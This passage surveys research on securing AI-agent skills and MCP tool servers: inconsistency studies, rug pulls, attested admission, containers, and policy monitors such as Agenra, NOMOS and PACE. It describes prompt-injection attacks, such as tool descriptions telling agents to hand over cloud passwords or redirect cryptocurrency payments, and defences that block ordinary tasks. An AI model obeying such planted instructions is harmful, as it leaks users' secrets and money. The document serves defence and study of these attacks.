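The benchmark consists of the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, and 133 from Skill-Inject, a collection for testing attacks on agents. Two reviewers examined every skill, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 442 separate inconsistencies in 319 skills, including 259 of the 500 popular ones.

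SkillConsist identified inconsistent skills with 86.85% precision and 89.03% recall, for an F1 score (which combines the two) of 87.93%. It was much worse at finding the specific inconsistencies, with an F1 score of 62.52%, and missed 185 of the 442. In 160 of those cases, it had retrieved the evidence it needed but failed to connect the two sides of the inconsistency.

Only 41 of the 442 inconsistencies found by Meng and colleagues, about 9%, were undeclared behaviours. In the study by Wu and colleagues, undeclared capabilities made up 54% of deviations. Part of the gap is probably because the two studies define a declaration differently. Wu and colleagues accept only the metadata, while Meng and colleagues accept any passage that describes what the skill offers, including a command example in the instructions. Wu and colleagues also count each capability separately, so one undeclared upload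 can produce several deviations.

Nobody has run the two methods on the same skills. Meng and colleagues left the other method out of their comparison because it had no public implementation. SkillConsist seems weak on undeclared behaviour, since it falsely reported 46 cases on a benchmark with only 41 real ones.

### Inconsistencies when the agent runs

A mistake in a skill's documentation may never affect a task. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repairing skills and measuring how much the agents improved.

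Researchers collected 488 skills from GitHub and 87 from a benchmark and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in them. These include mismatches between documents and code, conflicts between two documents, and false assumptions about the user's system. About two thirds of the skills had at least one inconsistency.

They then built 49 tasks, each designed to trigger one inconsistency, and made a copy of each skill with only that inconsistency repaired. Three models attempted every task three times without a skill, three times with the original and three times with the repaired copy. Software scored each result by the share of checks it passed:

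| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill | Gain from repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 0.136 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 0.085 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.023 |

Even a flawed skill helped every model, and repairing it helped some models far more than others. The models read the skill in 97.1% of the 441 paired runs, so the difference wasn't due to some models ignoring it. Following the inconsistency caused Haiku to fail in 30% of its runs, Qwen in 24% and DeepSeek in 12%. In those runs the repair raised the score by 0.366 on average, while in most others it made little difference. The most common cause of these failures was documentation that described something the code didn't do.

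Repairing a skill could also lower the agent's score. In 28 runs, the agent failed the relevant checks with both the original and the repaired skill, and scored 0.380 lower on average with the repaired one.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the number of inconsistencies in a skill is a poor guide to its risk. Their evidence supports this for the risk of task failure, but they did not measure security. They mostly left out undocumented capabilities, which they call "typically benign", whereas Wu and colleagues consider undeclared capabilities the main operational risk.

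Both could be right about the typical case, since Wu and colleagues also attribute most deviations to oversight. But a mail tool that secretly copied every message to its developer would still deliver the mail, so it could get a perfect score in these tests. Fan and colleagues' results are therefore no reason for a host to ignore undeclared behaviour.

The three studies compare as follows:

| | Wu and colleagues | Meng and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
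|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 49,943 | 633 | 575 |
| Skills with a mismatch | 80.0% or 91.0% | 50% | 67% |
| Mismatches found | 250,706 | 442 | 1,182 |
| Declared but missing | 46% | 49% | 27% |
| Present but undeclared | 54% | 9% | mostly left out |
| Who found them | software, with people checking a sample | human reviewers | software, with people confirming each one |

All three studies find mismatches in at least half of the skills, including many declared behaviours that the code doesn't implement. Missing behaviour can ruin a task, but it doesn't break a security contract. The studies disagree most about undeclared behaviour, which does break one.

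### Proofs shipped with a skill

None of these methods can show that a skill has no undeclared behaviour. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way to prove that a skill has none, based on the proof-carrying code that S3MS researchers had adapted for phones. So far this is one author's design, which he illustrates with a sample skill.

A skill's behaviour depends partly on its scripts and partly on the language model that reads its instructions. Software can analyse the scripts, but it cannot predict everything the model will do. Metere therefore treats the model as an adversary that may request anything, and restricts which requests the runtime (the software that runs the agent) will carry out.

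The property to prove is

Π(τ) ⊆ D

Here τ is the sequence of tool calls and script effects in a session, Π(τ) is the set of capabilities that appear in τ, and D is again the declared set.

The sample skill fetches a web page from example.com, stores it in a cache and summarises it. It declares network access to that domain and permission to read the cache. The proof has three parts:

1. **Static analysis of the scripts.** An analyser works out every effect that a script could have. Where it can't tell, for example because the script evaluates text as code, it assumes that anything could happen. In the sample skill it finds that the script also *writes* to the cache, which the skill had not declared. The operator can add this capability to the declaration or change the script.
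2. **Typed tool-call messages.** The runtime gives its function for carrying out tool calls the type {e | cap(e) ∈ D} → Result. This means that the function accepts a message e only if the capability it needs is in D. If a malicious web page persuades the model to request a payment, the message has the wrong type and never reaches the payment service.
3. **Bounded model checking.** A solver looks for a sequence of messages, up to a fixed length, in which something changes without a matching approved entry in the audit log. For the sample skill, Metere reports that there is no such sequence of up to 100 messages. In longer sessions, the runtime makes the same comparison as it goes along.

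The skill ships with four evidence files. Three contain the results of these steps, and the fourth is a signed statement that ties them to the skill's manifest. When the runtime loads the skill, it checks the signature and repeats all three steps. If any of them fails, the skill loses its verified status, and the runtime goes back to asking for human approval more often.

Metere's runtime repeats the analysis and uses the shipped results mainly for comparison. The evidence therefore saves less work than in Dam and Lundblad's system, where the phone only checked a finished proof.

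The published software is also much simpler than the theory. It uses text patterns instead of a full program analyser, an ordinary run-time check instead of a type checker, and a search through every possible sequence instead of a solver. The proof assumes an analyser that never misses an effect, but text patterns can miss a call written in an unusual way.

The published exhaustive search could not reproduce the sample result because there are too many sequences to check. With three declared capabilities, each message has four possibilities, one for each capability and one for anything undeclared, so there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences of 100 messages.

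The theory also has a gap, because Metere's definition of τ includes requests that the runtime refuses, and nothing can stop a model from requesting an undeclared capability. The argument therefore supports only the slightly weaker claim that no undeclared capability is ever *used*.

Even a flawless proof of this kind would guarantee less than a ConSpec contract. If the mail tool declares that it sends mail, the property holds however many messages it sends. It also holds if the tool reads a private file before sending, as long as it has declared both capabilities. The model checker already examines sequences of messages, so it could in principle check limits on number and order, but Metere doesn't use it for this.

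The proof doesn't cover ordinary replies either. A model that reveals a secret in a message to the user has not called a tool, so it has used no capability.

### Tools that change after approval

For a skill on the user's machine, a signature over the files shows whether they have changed since somebody checked them. This doesn't work for a remote MCP server because the host never receives its code. The operator can replace the program at any time without changing the server's address.

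*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists this among 38 threats to MCP systems and calls it a "rug pull". In one scenario, a developer approves a harmless calculator server. Six months later an attacker takes over the maintainer's account and adds an instruction to the tool's description that makes agents hand over cloud passwords. In another, an attacker buys a server's expired domain, so every client connects to the attacker's machine.

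They recommend that servers sign their tool definitions and that hosts *pin* them. To pin a definition, the host stores its hash when the user approves the tool, then asks for approval again if the hash changes.

Users could face many of these requests. According to *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), by the latest versions developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its original sample and withdrawn another 22.1%. People who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading them.

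An update can give a tool more access even if it is backward compatible, meaning that every old call still works. *SchemaCaps* (2026) found a mobile-automation server that added two arguments for local file paths to 37 of its tools. All the old calls remained valid, so a host that skipped backward-compatible updates to reduce the number of checks would have let the new arguments through.

A host can't use the public MCP registry for this comparison, because the registry's format has no field for tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in any of them. The host therefore has to keep its own copy of what the user approved. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, recommends tying each approval to the exact content and rechecking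 every server regularly, rather than concentrating on servers that have changed before.

Pinning also misses changes in the code behind a definition. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that two releases of the reference Git server have the same relevant definition but can treat the same call differently. In GitHub's own server, the definition did change between versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0. If an agent creates a repository without saying whether it should be private, version 1.3.0 makes it public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. An agent that prepares the call for 1.4.0 could publish confidential code if the operator has gone back to 1.3.0.

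A tool's behaviour can also be tested directly. *ProbeID* (2026) sends a tool the same test calls at different times and compares the answers. It rechecked 16 servers up to 77 days after the first check and found that seven tools had changed their behaviour, although every server still reported its original version number. In a simulated rug pull, testing tools before use reduced corrupted calls from 93 out of 1,476 to 20 out of 1,159.

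These tests also have limits. Some answers change for harmless reasons, and a malicious server that recognised the test calls could respond to them as declared. Testing a mail tool would require sending mail.

### Attested admission of remote servers

A host can at least check who runs a server and restrict which of its tools the agent may call. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes an optional addition to MCP for this purpose. The work began because Metere wanted his own agent system, Enclawed, to use Google's mail, calendar and file servers without giving the model access to every tool they offer.

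In this scheme, a server publishes a short signed document at a standard web address. The document identifies the server and its publisher and gives a clearance level, which is the most sensitive kind of data the server may handle. Before admitting the server, the host checks that:

- the signing key is on the host's list of trusted keys and has not expired
- the key's owner has the authority to approve that clearance level
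- the signature is valid
- the level is high enough for the data involved
- the document applies to the server's address, if it names any addresses

The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server. If the list for a mail server contains only tools for searching and drafting, the host refuses a request to delete every message and sends nothing over the network. It does so even if the server advertises a deletion tool and an attacker has manipulated the model into calling it. The host records its decisions in a log that reveals later tampering. When a server fails the checks, the host blocks it in the stricter of two modes and issues a warning in the other.

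In tests, a small language model invented 27,025 different tool names to get around the host's list of accepted tool names and forged 14,378 signed documents, all of which the host rejected. These high counts are weak evidence of security, because the host accepts only exact names from its list and the model had no trusted key to sign with. The hand-built tests were more informative because they exposed a flaw in how an earlier version tied documents to server addresses.

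Google's servers don't publish such a document, so the Enclawed agent relies on a locally signed extension that contains Google's address and the list of permitted tools. The list still protects the user, but nobody has attested anything on Google's side.

When a server does publish a document, the signature covers the server's identity and clearance level, but not its code or tool definitions. Metere states that the scheme does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools, and he leaves later changes to a separate monitor. If an approved `send_mail` tool starts copying messages to its developer, the tool's name stays the same and every admission check still passes.

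The scheme also has no online way to revoke a stolen signing key. Until the key expires or the host's operator removes it from the trusted list, a thief can use it to vouch for new servers.

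## How to enforce limits on tools that an agent combines

A host that cannot prove that a tool follows its declaration can still limit what the tool accesses while it runs. Many MCP servers need such limits because they run as ordinary programs on the user's computer, with all the user's privileges. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes the tested system for these servers that is most similar to security-by-contract. Each server comes with a manifest of the kinds of access it needs, and the user chooses which files and network hosts it may use. The server runs in a container, an isolated environment that blocks all other access.

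### Manifests, consent and containers

To choose a vocabulary, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and worked out which Android permissions each would need. They dropped permissions that only make sense on a phone, merged overlapping ones and added some for desktop computers. This left 18 capabilities:

| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | read, write, delete |
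| System | read environment variables, set them, run commands, control processes |
| Network | outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | location, notifications, read the clipboard, write to the clipboard |

(Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, often including passwords for online services.)

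A manifest contains a short description of the server and a list of these capabilities. Suppose an agent writes documentation for a program, using one server for files and another for web pages. The file server's manifest lists reading and writing, and the web server's lists outgoing connections. AgentBound then works as follows:

1. It asks the user to turn each capability into a concrete permission. The user lets the file server read the source code and write to one README file, and lets the web server contact one documentation site.
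2. If the agent asks for a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, such as access to environment variables, AgentBound stops the run.
3. Otherwise it starts each server in its own container, which holds only the permitted directories and variables. A firewall blocks all network addresses except those of the permitted hosts.

A developer whose server contacts only one host can list that host in the manifest. Permissions that change from run to run, such as which directory the server can work in, need the user's consent each time.

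AgentBound's manifest corresponds to a contract and the user's choices to a policy, but AgentBound monitors a server even when the two match. Because every server runs in a container, a developer gains nothing from a false manifest and doesn't need to supply evidence that the server complies with it. Model-carrying code also monitored every program, but this slowed programs noticeably. AgentBound added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each file, network or environment operation on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on Linux. Starting a server took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer. Since an agent usually starts a server once and then waits much longer for its model, there is little reason to exempt matching servers from monitoring.

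AgentBound's enforcement has gaps. It installs a server's package before it turns on the firewall, so code that a malicious package runs during installation may have unrestricted network access. The firewall filters by IP address, which several websites can share, so allowing one website can also allow others. Access to cameras and microphones is all or nothing. The container can only hold a server that runs on the user's own machine, so this method cannot restrict remote servers.

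### How accurate the manifests are

Existing servers have no manifests, so Bühler and colleagues generated them from source code and documentation. They took the 300 MCP servers with the most GitHub stars from a public directory and could download 296. For each one, GPT-5-mini drafted five manifests and GPT-5 merged them. According to the results, 83% of the servers make outgoing connections, 80% read environment variables, 74% read files and 49% write them.

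The researchers then sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers and asked whether they were correct. They report an accuracy of 80.9%, based on 17 acceptances and four rejections. Four more manifests were still under discussion, and 74% of the developers did not reply. No developer reported a missing capability. One rejected a manifest because it included file access for a server that only called online services.

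Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and these agreed with the generated ones on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. (This comparison counts 17 capabilities per server rather than 18, perhaps because it treats writing and deleting files as one.) An average server needs only about three capabilities, so even an empty manifest would already agree on roughly 80% of the entries. The number of exact matches is more informative, and 28 of the 48 generated manifests were identical to the handwritten ones. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities that the generated manifest had left out. Such an omission makes a server fail rather than giving it too much access, so somebody is likely to notice it.

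### What the container stops

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that steals the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. The theft succeeded without AgentBound. When AgentBound's container blocked only the network, the server could read the key but not send it. When the container also withheld the file, the server couldn't read the key.

They then tried AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight, including servers that secretly switched to an attacker's address and servers that tried to read files or run commands outside their permissions. Five attacks got through. The remaining server combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped some of them.

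The successful attacks either stayed within the access that the user had granted or changed only what the model wrote. In one, the description of a time tool contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. The transfer server then contacted its usual host with a different recipient, which no list of permitted hosts can detect. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also conclude that AgentBound prevented every attack that targets system resources and exceeds its permissions, but this is true almost by definition.

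### When the model chooses the order of calls

A phone application's code determines the order of its calls. An analyst can read the Weather app's code, for example, and confirm that it requests a forecast and then displays it. An agent has no such code to read. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) contrasts MCP with ordinary web services, where a developer's code determines which request comes next. With MCP, the model selects the next request based on whatever is in its context.

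That context includes text from strangers, and an e-mail can contain an instruction to publish the rest of the mailbox. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, therefore assume that an attacker can influence which tools an agent calls, with which arguments and in which order.

Separate limits on each tool sometimes still stop such an attack. Bühler and colleagues imagine an attacker telling the documentation agent to erase every file it reads and send the contents to a malicious website. Both steps fail because the file server can only read the source code and the web server can't reach that website. But if the permitted documentation site accepted public comments, the agent could post the code there without exceeding either server's permissions.

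The model's role also limits what a check before installation can achieve. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail skill whose code always sends a message that the model has written. Two versions of the skill have identical code and interfaces, but one tells the model to use a fixed template and the other tells it to copy a password into the message. The paper proves that if the evidence gives both versions the same verdict, no sound check can exempt either from monitoring, because the same verdict forces the same decision. This does not rule out a check that can tell the two sets of instructions apart.

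### Two tools that are safe alone

Suppose one tool only reads mail and another only posts to the web. The owner's policy is that nothing may go to the web after the agent has read mail. In ConSpec style, with a persistent boolean `mailRead` that starts as false, the clauses are:

```
BEFORE Mail.Read(string folder)
PERFORM
  true -> { mailRead = true; }

BEFORE Web.Post(string url, string text)
PERFORM
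  !mailRead -> { skip; }
```

The mail reader's contract permits `Mail.Read` and rules out `Web.Post`. It matches the policy because a program that never posts can't post after reading mail. The web poster's contract permits `Web.Post` and rules out `Mail.Read`. It also matches the policy, because `mailRead` stays false as long as that tool runs alone.

Nothing is wrong with either result, but an agent can use both tools. Write C₁ and C₂ for the sequences that the two contracts permit, P for those that the policy permits, and C₁ ∥ C₂ for every way of merging a sequence from C₁ with one from C₂. The two matches establish

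C₁ ⊆ P and C₂ ⊆ P

but the host needs

C₁ ∥ C₂ ⊆ P

This fails after two calls. The agent reads a message and then posts it.

At run time, the outcome depends on the policy's scope. Under Session scope, each tool has its own copy of `mailRead`, whereas under Global scope all tools share one:

| Call | Session scope | Global scope |
|---|---|---|
| Start | false for both tools | false |
| `Mail.Read("inbox")` | true for the reader, false for the poster | true |
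| `Web.Post(…)` | allowed, because the poster's copy is false | refused |

The host is the natural place for this monitor because the calls to both tools go through the host. Separate monitors inlined into the two tools would work only if they shared the variable.

Global scope is probably stricter than the owner wants. Nothing sets `mailRead` back to false, so once the agent has read a single message, no tool may post to the web again. ConSpec has no scope for "all tools during one task". A host could get the same effect by treating the agent as the application and its tools as the platform's methods, with one session for each task. The variable would then start as false in every task. But an agent that saved a message to a file in one task could post it in the next, because `mailRead` would be false again.

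The policy also has to cover every route to the web, so it needs a clause for tools that only fetch pages. These tools can send data too. In the attack on the documentation agent, the stolen text travels inside the address of a page that the agent asks to read.

### Checking combinations in advance

The host could look for such problems before the agent starts by matching all the contracts together. The joint automaton has to record the state of every contract, because the model may switch tools at any moment. Ten contracts with three states each give

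3¹⁰ = 59,049

joint states. Combining these with the two ordinary states of the mail policy gives up to 118,098, and an eleventh tool would triple the number. As in S3MS, a search can skip the unreachable ones, but it has to visit all the others to confirm a match.

If all ten tools together match the policy, so does any smaller selection of them, because an agent can always leave a tool unused. If they don't match, the host still has to find out which tools to separate. Testing the 45 pairs is not enough, because a policy might forbid web posts only after the agent has read both mail and private files, and breaking that policy takes three tools.

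The host can check the mail policy with much less computation by ignoring the contracts' states and listing every call that any of the tools might ever make. If the list contains both `Mail.Read` and `Web.Post`, the set of tools fails. This test uses no joint states, but for policies with counters it could reject safe combinations.

The answer is rarely useful, though, because an assistant with access to mail and the web will always fail, whatever its user asks it to do. In most cases, the answer will show only that the host needs a monitor.

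### Following values from one call to the next

A monitor can be more precise if it records which data a call uses as well as which calls came before it. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built Agenra, which does this with a policy language and a monitor. They wrote the monitor's core in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program.

Their main example is an agent that must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once:

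1. The agent reads the report. The monitor stores it, labels it Confidential and gives the agent a handle, which is a reference to the stored value.
2. The agent calls Sanitize, a trusted function that keeps only approved fields. The monitor labels the result Public, and the original stays Confidential.
3. The agent looks up Alice in a directory. The monitor stores the address from this particular lookup as the only permitted recipient.
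4. The agent asks to send the result. The monitor checks that the text is Public and came from Sanitize, that the recipient is the stored address and that the agent hasn't yet used its one permitted send.

The monitor counts the send before the mail tool runs, so a failed attempt still counts toward the limit. If the agent combines two values, the result takes the more restrictive label, so adding the original report to the public summary makes the whole message Confidential. With rules like these, an agent that had read Alice's mail could still post a public file to the web. Agenra also has rules that depend only on the agent's past actions, such as one that requires a review between reading a document and sending it.

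Much of the work concerns changes to policies with quotas. Suppose a policy lists a permission to delete B once, followed by a permission to delete A once, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. If the owner widens the first permission to "A or B", deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. The change breaks a legitimate task that deletes A and then B, and it also lets the agent delete A twice. In a set of 51 changes that the researchers wrote themselves, Agenra's checks certified all 21 that broke no task and none of the 30 that did. A certified change isn't necessarily safe, since raising the send quota to two preserved every task but also allowed a second message.

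Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues also measured how quickly a search through possible runs grows as the runs get longer. For the report task, which has six tools, the search visited 66,575 nodes in 0.8 seconds when runs were limited to six events. With a limit of eight events, it visited 12.3 million nodes, about 185 times as many, and took 154 seconds. It found no forbidden send.

In tests with real agents under a fixed set of attacks, an unguarded Qwen model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and an unguarded Hermes model in one of 20. Agenra reduced both counts to zero, but so did a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand. With or without a guard, the attacks kept Qwen from finishing 15 of its 20 tasks and Hermes from finishing 10. These trials used an earlier policy that did not require the text to come from Sanitize. When the researchers replayed the recorded calls, that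 policy allowed five of them that the handwritten guard blocked. The newer rule blocks those five. In a separate test with GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even against unguarded Claude models, so that test could not show whether a guard helps.

Agenra requires someone to declare, for every tool, where its data comes from and goes to, which arguments it takes, which effects it has on which targets, and which fields of its results the monitor may rely on. The monitor treats these declarations as correct. When the researchers registered a tool with fewer effects than it really had, the monitor allowed a deletion that the declaration didn't mention.

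### Rules from a written policy

Many organisations have written policies, but few have formal ones. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns written policies into rules for tool calls. A language model proposes the rules, and ordinary software repairs or rejects the faulty ones. A simple gate then applies the resulting rules to each call without using a language model.

The gate stores facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. It ignores what the agent claims, so an injected statement that the user has approved a transfer has no effect. Each user confirmation covers one change, so the agent must ask again before making a second change or retrying one that failed.

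The repairs matter because language models write rules that sound right but can't work. The model turned the sentence "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that log users in. In a test without repairs, eight of the 14 rules for an airline and three of the five for a shop could not work.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service. It cut the share of changes that broke the written policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. The airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353, but it did not complete fewer tasks. The violation rates cover only the parts of each policy that the researchers had encoded in a separate checker. They have published the rules but not the software.

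On AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, the gate reduced successful attacks on a banking agent from 46.5% to zero. In eight of the 288 runs, however, the agent made an injected payment to someone the user had dealt with before. The policy allowed payments to known recipients, so the gate did not block them.

NOMOS needs less from a tool than Agenra does. It uses tool and argument names, which MCP definitions already contain, and a list of the tools that change data. Somebody also has to prepare a table of which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments each condition reads. The tools' results must be structured enough for the gate to extract facts from them.

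Mismatched names can also stop a rule from working. One rule checked an argument called `recipient`, but the mail tool's argument was called `recipients`, so the rule never fired. In that office suite, five of the six links between rules and tools were broken for reasons like this, and 7.7% of attacks succeeded, about as many as with no gate. After Yu and colleagues added an automatic check for such mismatches, newly compiled rules stopped every attack in the suite.

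### Comparing a call with the user's request

PACE runs two checks just before each tool call. The first uses a graph of the task so far, which links each value to the calls that produced and used it. PACE looks for a path from private data or untrusted text to a harmful effect of the new call. If it finds one, it tries to cut the path, usually by blocking the call. The second check compares the call's effects with what the user asked for. For example, a request to pay a bill does not authorize the agent to change a password.

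In the two-tool case, the first check would detect a web post that contained text from a private message, even in some common encodings, but it would miss a paraphrase or a translation. The second check would block the post, whatever its wording, if the user had not asked for one.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. PACE had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced the share of work that agents completed by at most 2.9 percentage points. In a small test where the attacker could adapt to the defence, 21 of 30 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against PACE. Its weakest result was on a benchmark of injected instructions, where it reduced the success rate of attacks on an OpenAI model from 50.5% to 30.8%.

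The mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version than the one tested, in which a call that fails the path check never runs in its original form. The tested version can restore such a call if the second check approves it, and the proof about paths doesn't cover restored calls.

PACE refuses any call to a tool that lacks a schema describing its arguments and effects, including whether each effect is reversible. An ordinary MCP definition contains only part of this information. PACE's guarantees also depend on the tool having no hidden effects.

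The four systems compare as follows:

| | What somebody must declare for each tool | What happens if the declaration leaves something out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | Kinds of access, then specific files and hosts | The container blocks the undeclared access |
| Agenra | Sources and destinations of data, arguments, effects and their targets | The monitor can let an undeclared effect through |
| NOMOS | Arguments, whether the tool changes data, which conditions it can satisfy | A rule may never fire |
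| PACE | Arguments, effects, whether each effect is reversible | PACE refuses a call without a schema but misses hidden effects |

Only AgentBound can catch a tool that does more than it declares. The other three have access only to the agent's request to the tool and must rely on the tool's declaration for the rest, so a host would benefit from combining one of them with a container.

### When a history rule blocks harmless work

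Suppose Alice asks her agent to read an invitation in her mail and post the date on her club's website. The two-tool policy forbids this sequence even though Alice asked for it.

The results for NOMOS show how expensive this problem can be. On AgentDojo, its rules mostly required the user to have named the target of an action, such as the recipient of a message. Yu and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete when nobody was attacking it:

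| Type of work | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Office | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The drops for travel and banking are small enough to be chance, but the chat agent became almost useless. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a task requires the agent to act on information it found by reading. People usually name the person they want to pay, but in a chat they ask for things like a summary of the article that Bob posted, so the agent has to open a link that the user never mentioned. The gate can't distinguish this from an attack. A flat ban on posting after reading mail would be even stricter, because it would apply even when the user had named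 the website.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested PACE's two checks separately on a smaller set of cases. With the path check alone, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 76.8% to 13.6%, and on another benchmark it fell from 66.7% to zero. Checking effects against the user's request stopped all the AgentDojo attacks in this set too, and the agent still completed 64.6% of the tasks. This suggests that the user's request is often a better guide than what the agent has read. The request helps less when it is as broad as "deal with my inbox", which could authorise almost anything.

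The objection is therefore serious for agents whose job is to act on what they read, and fairly weak for those that make payments or change accounts. Instead of refusing, a host can also show Alice the exact text and the website's address and ask her to approve that one post, as Agenra allows for a single call. To keep such questions rare, the host should ask only when private data might leave the device. A flat ban is better for passwords and keys, because hardly any task needs to publish them.
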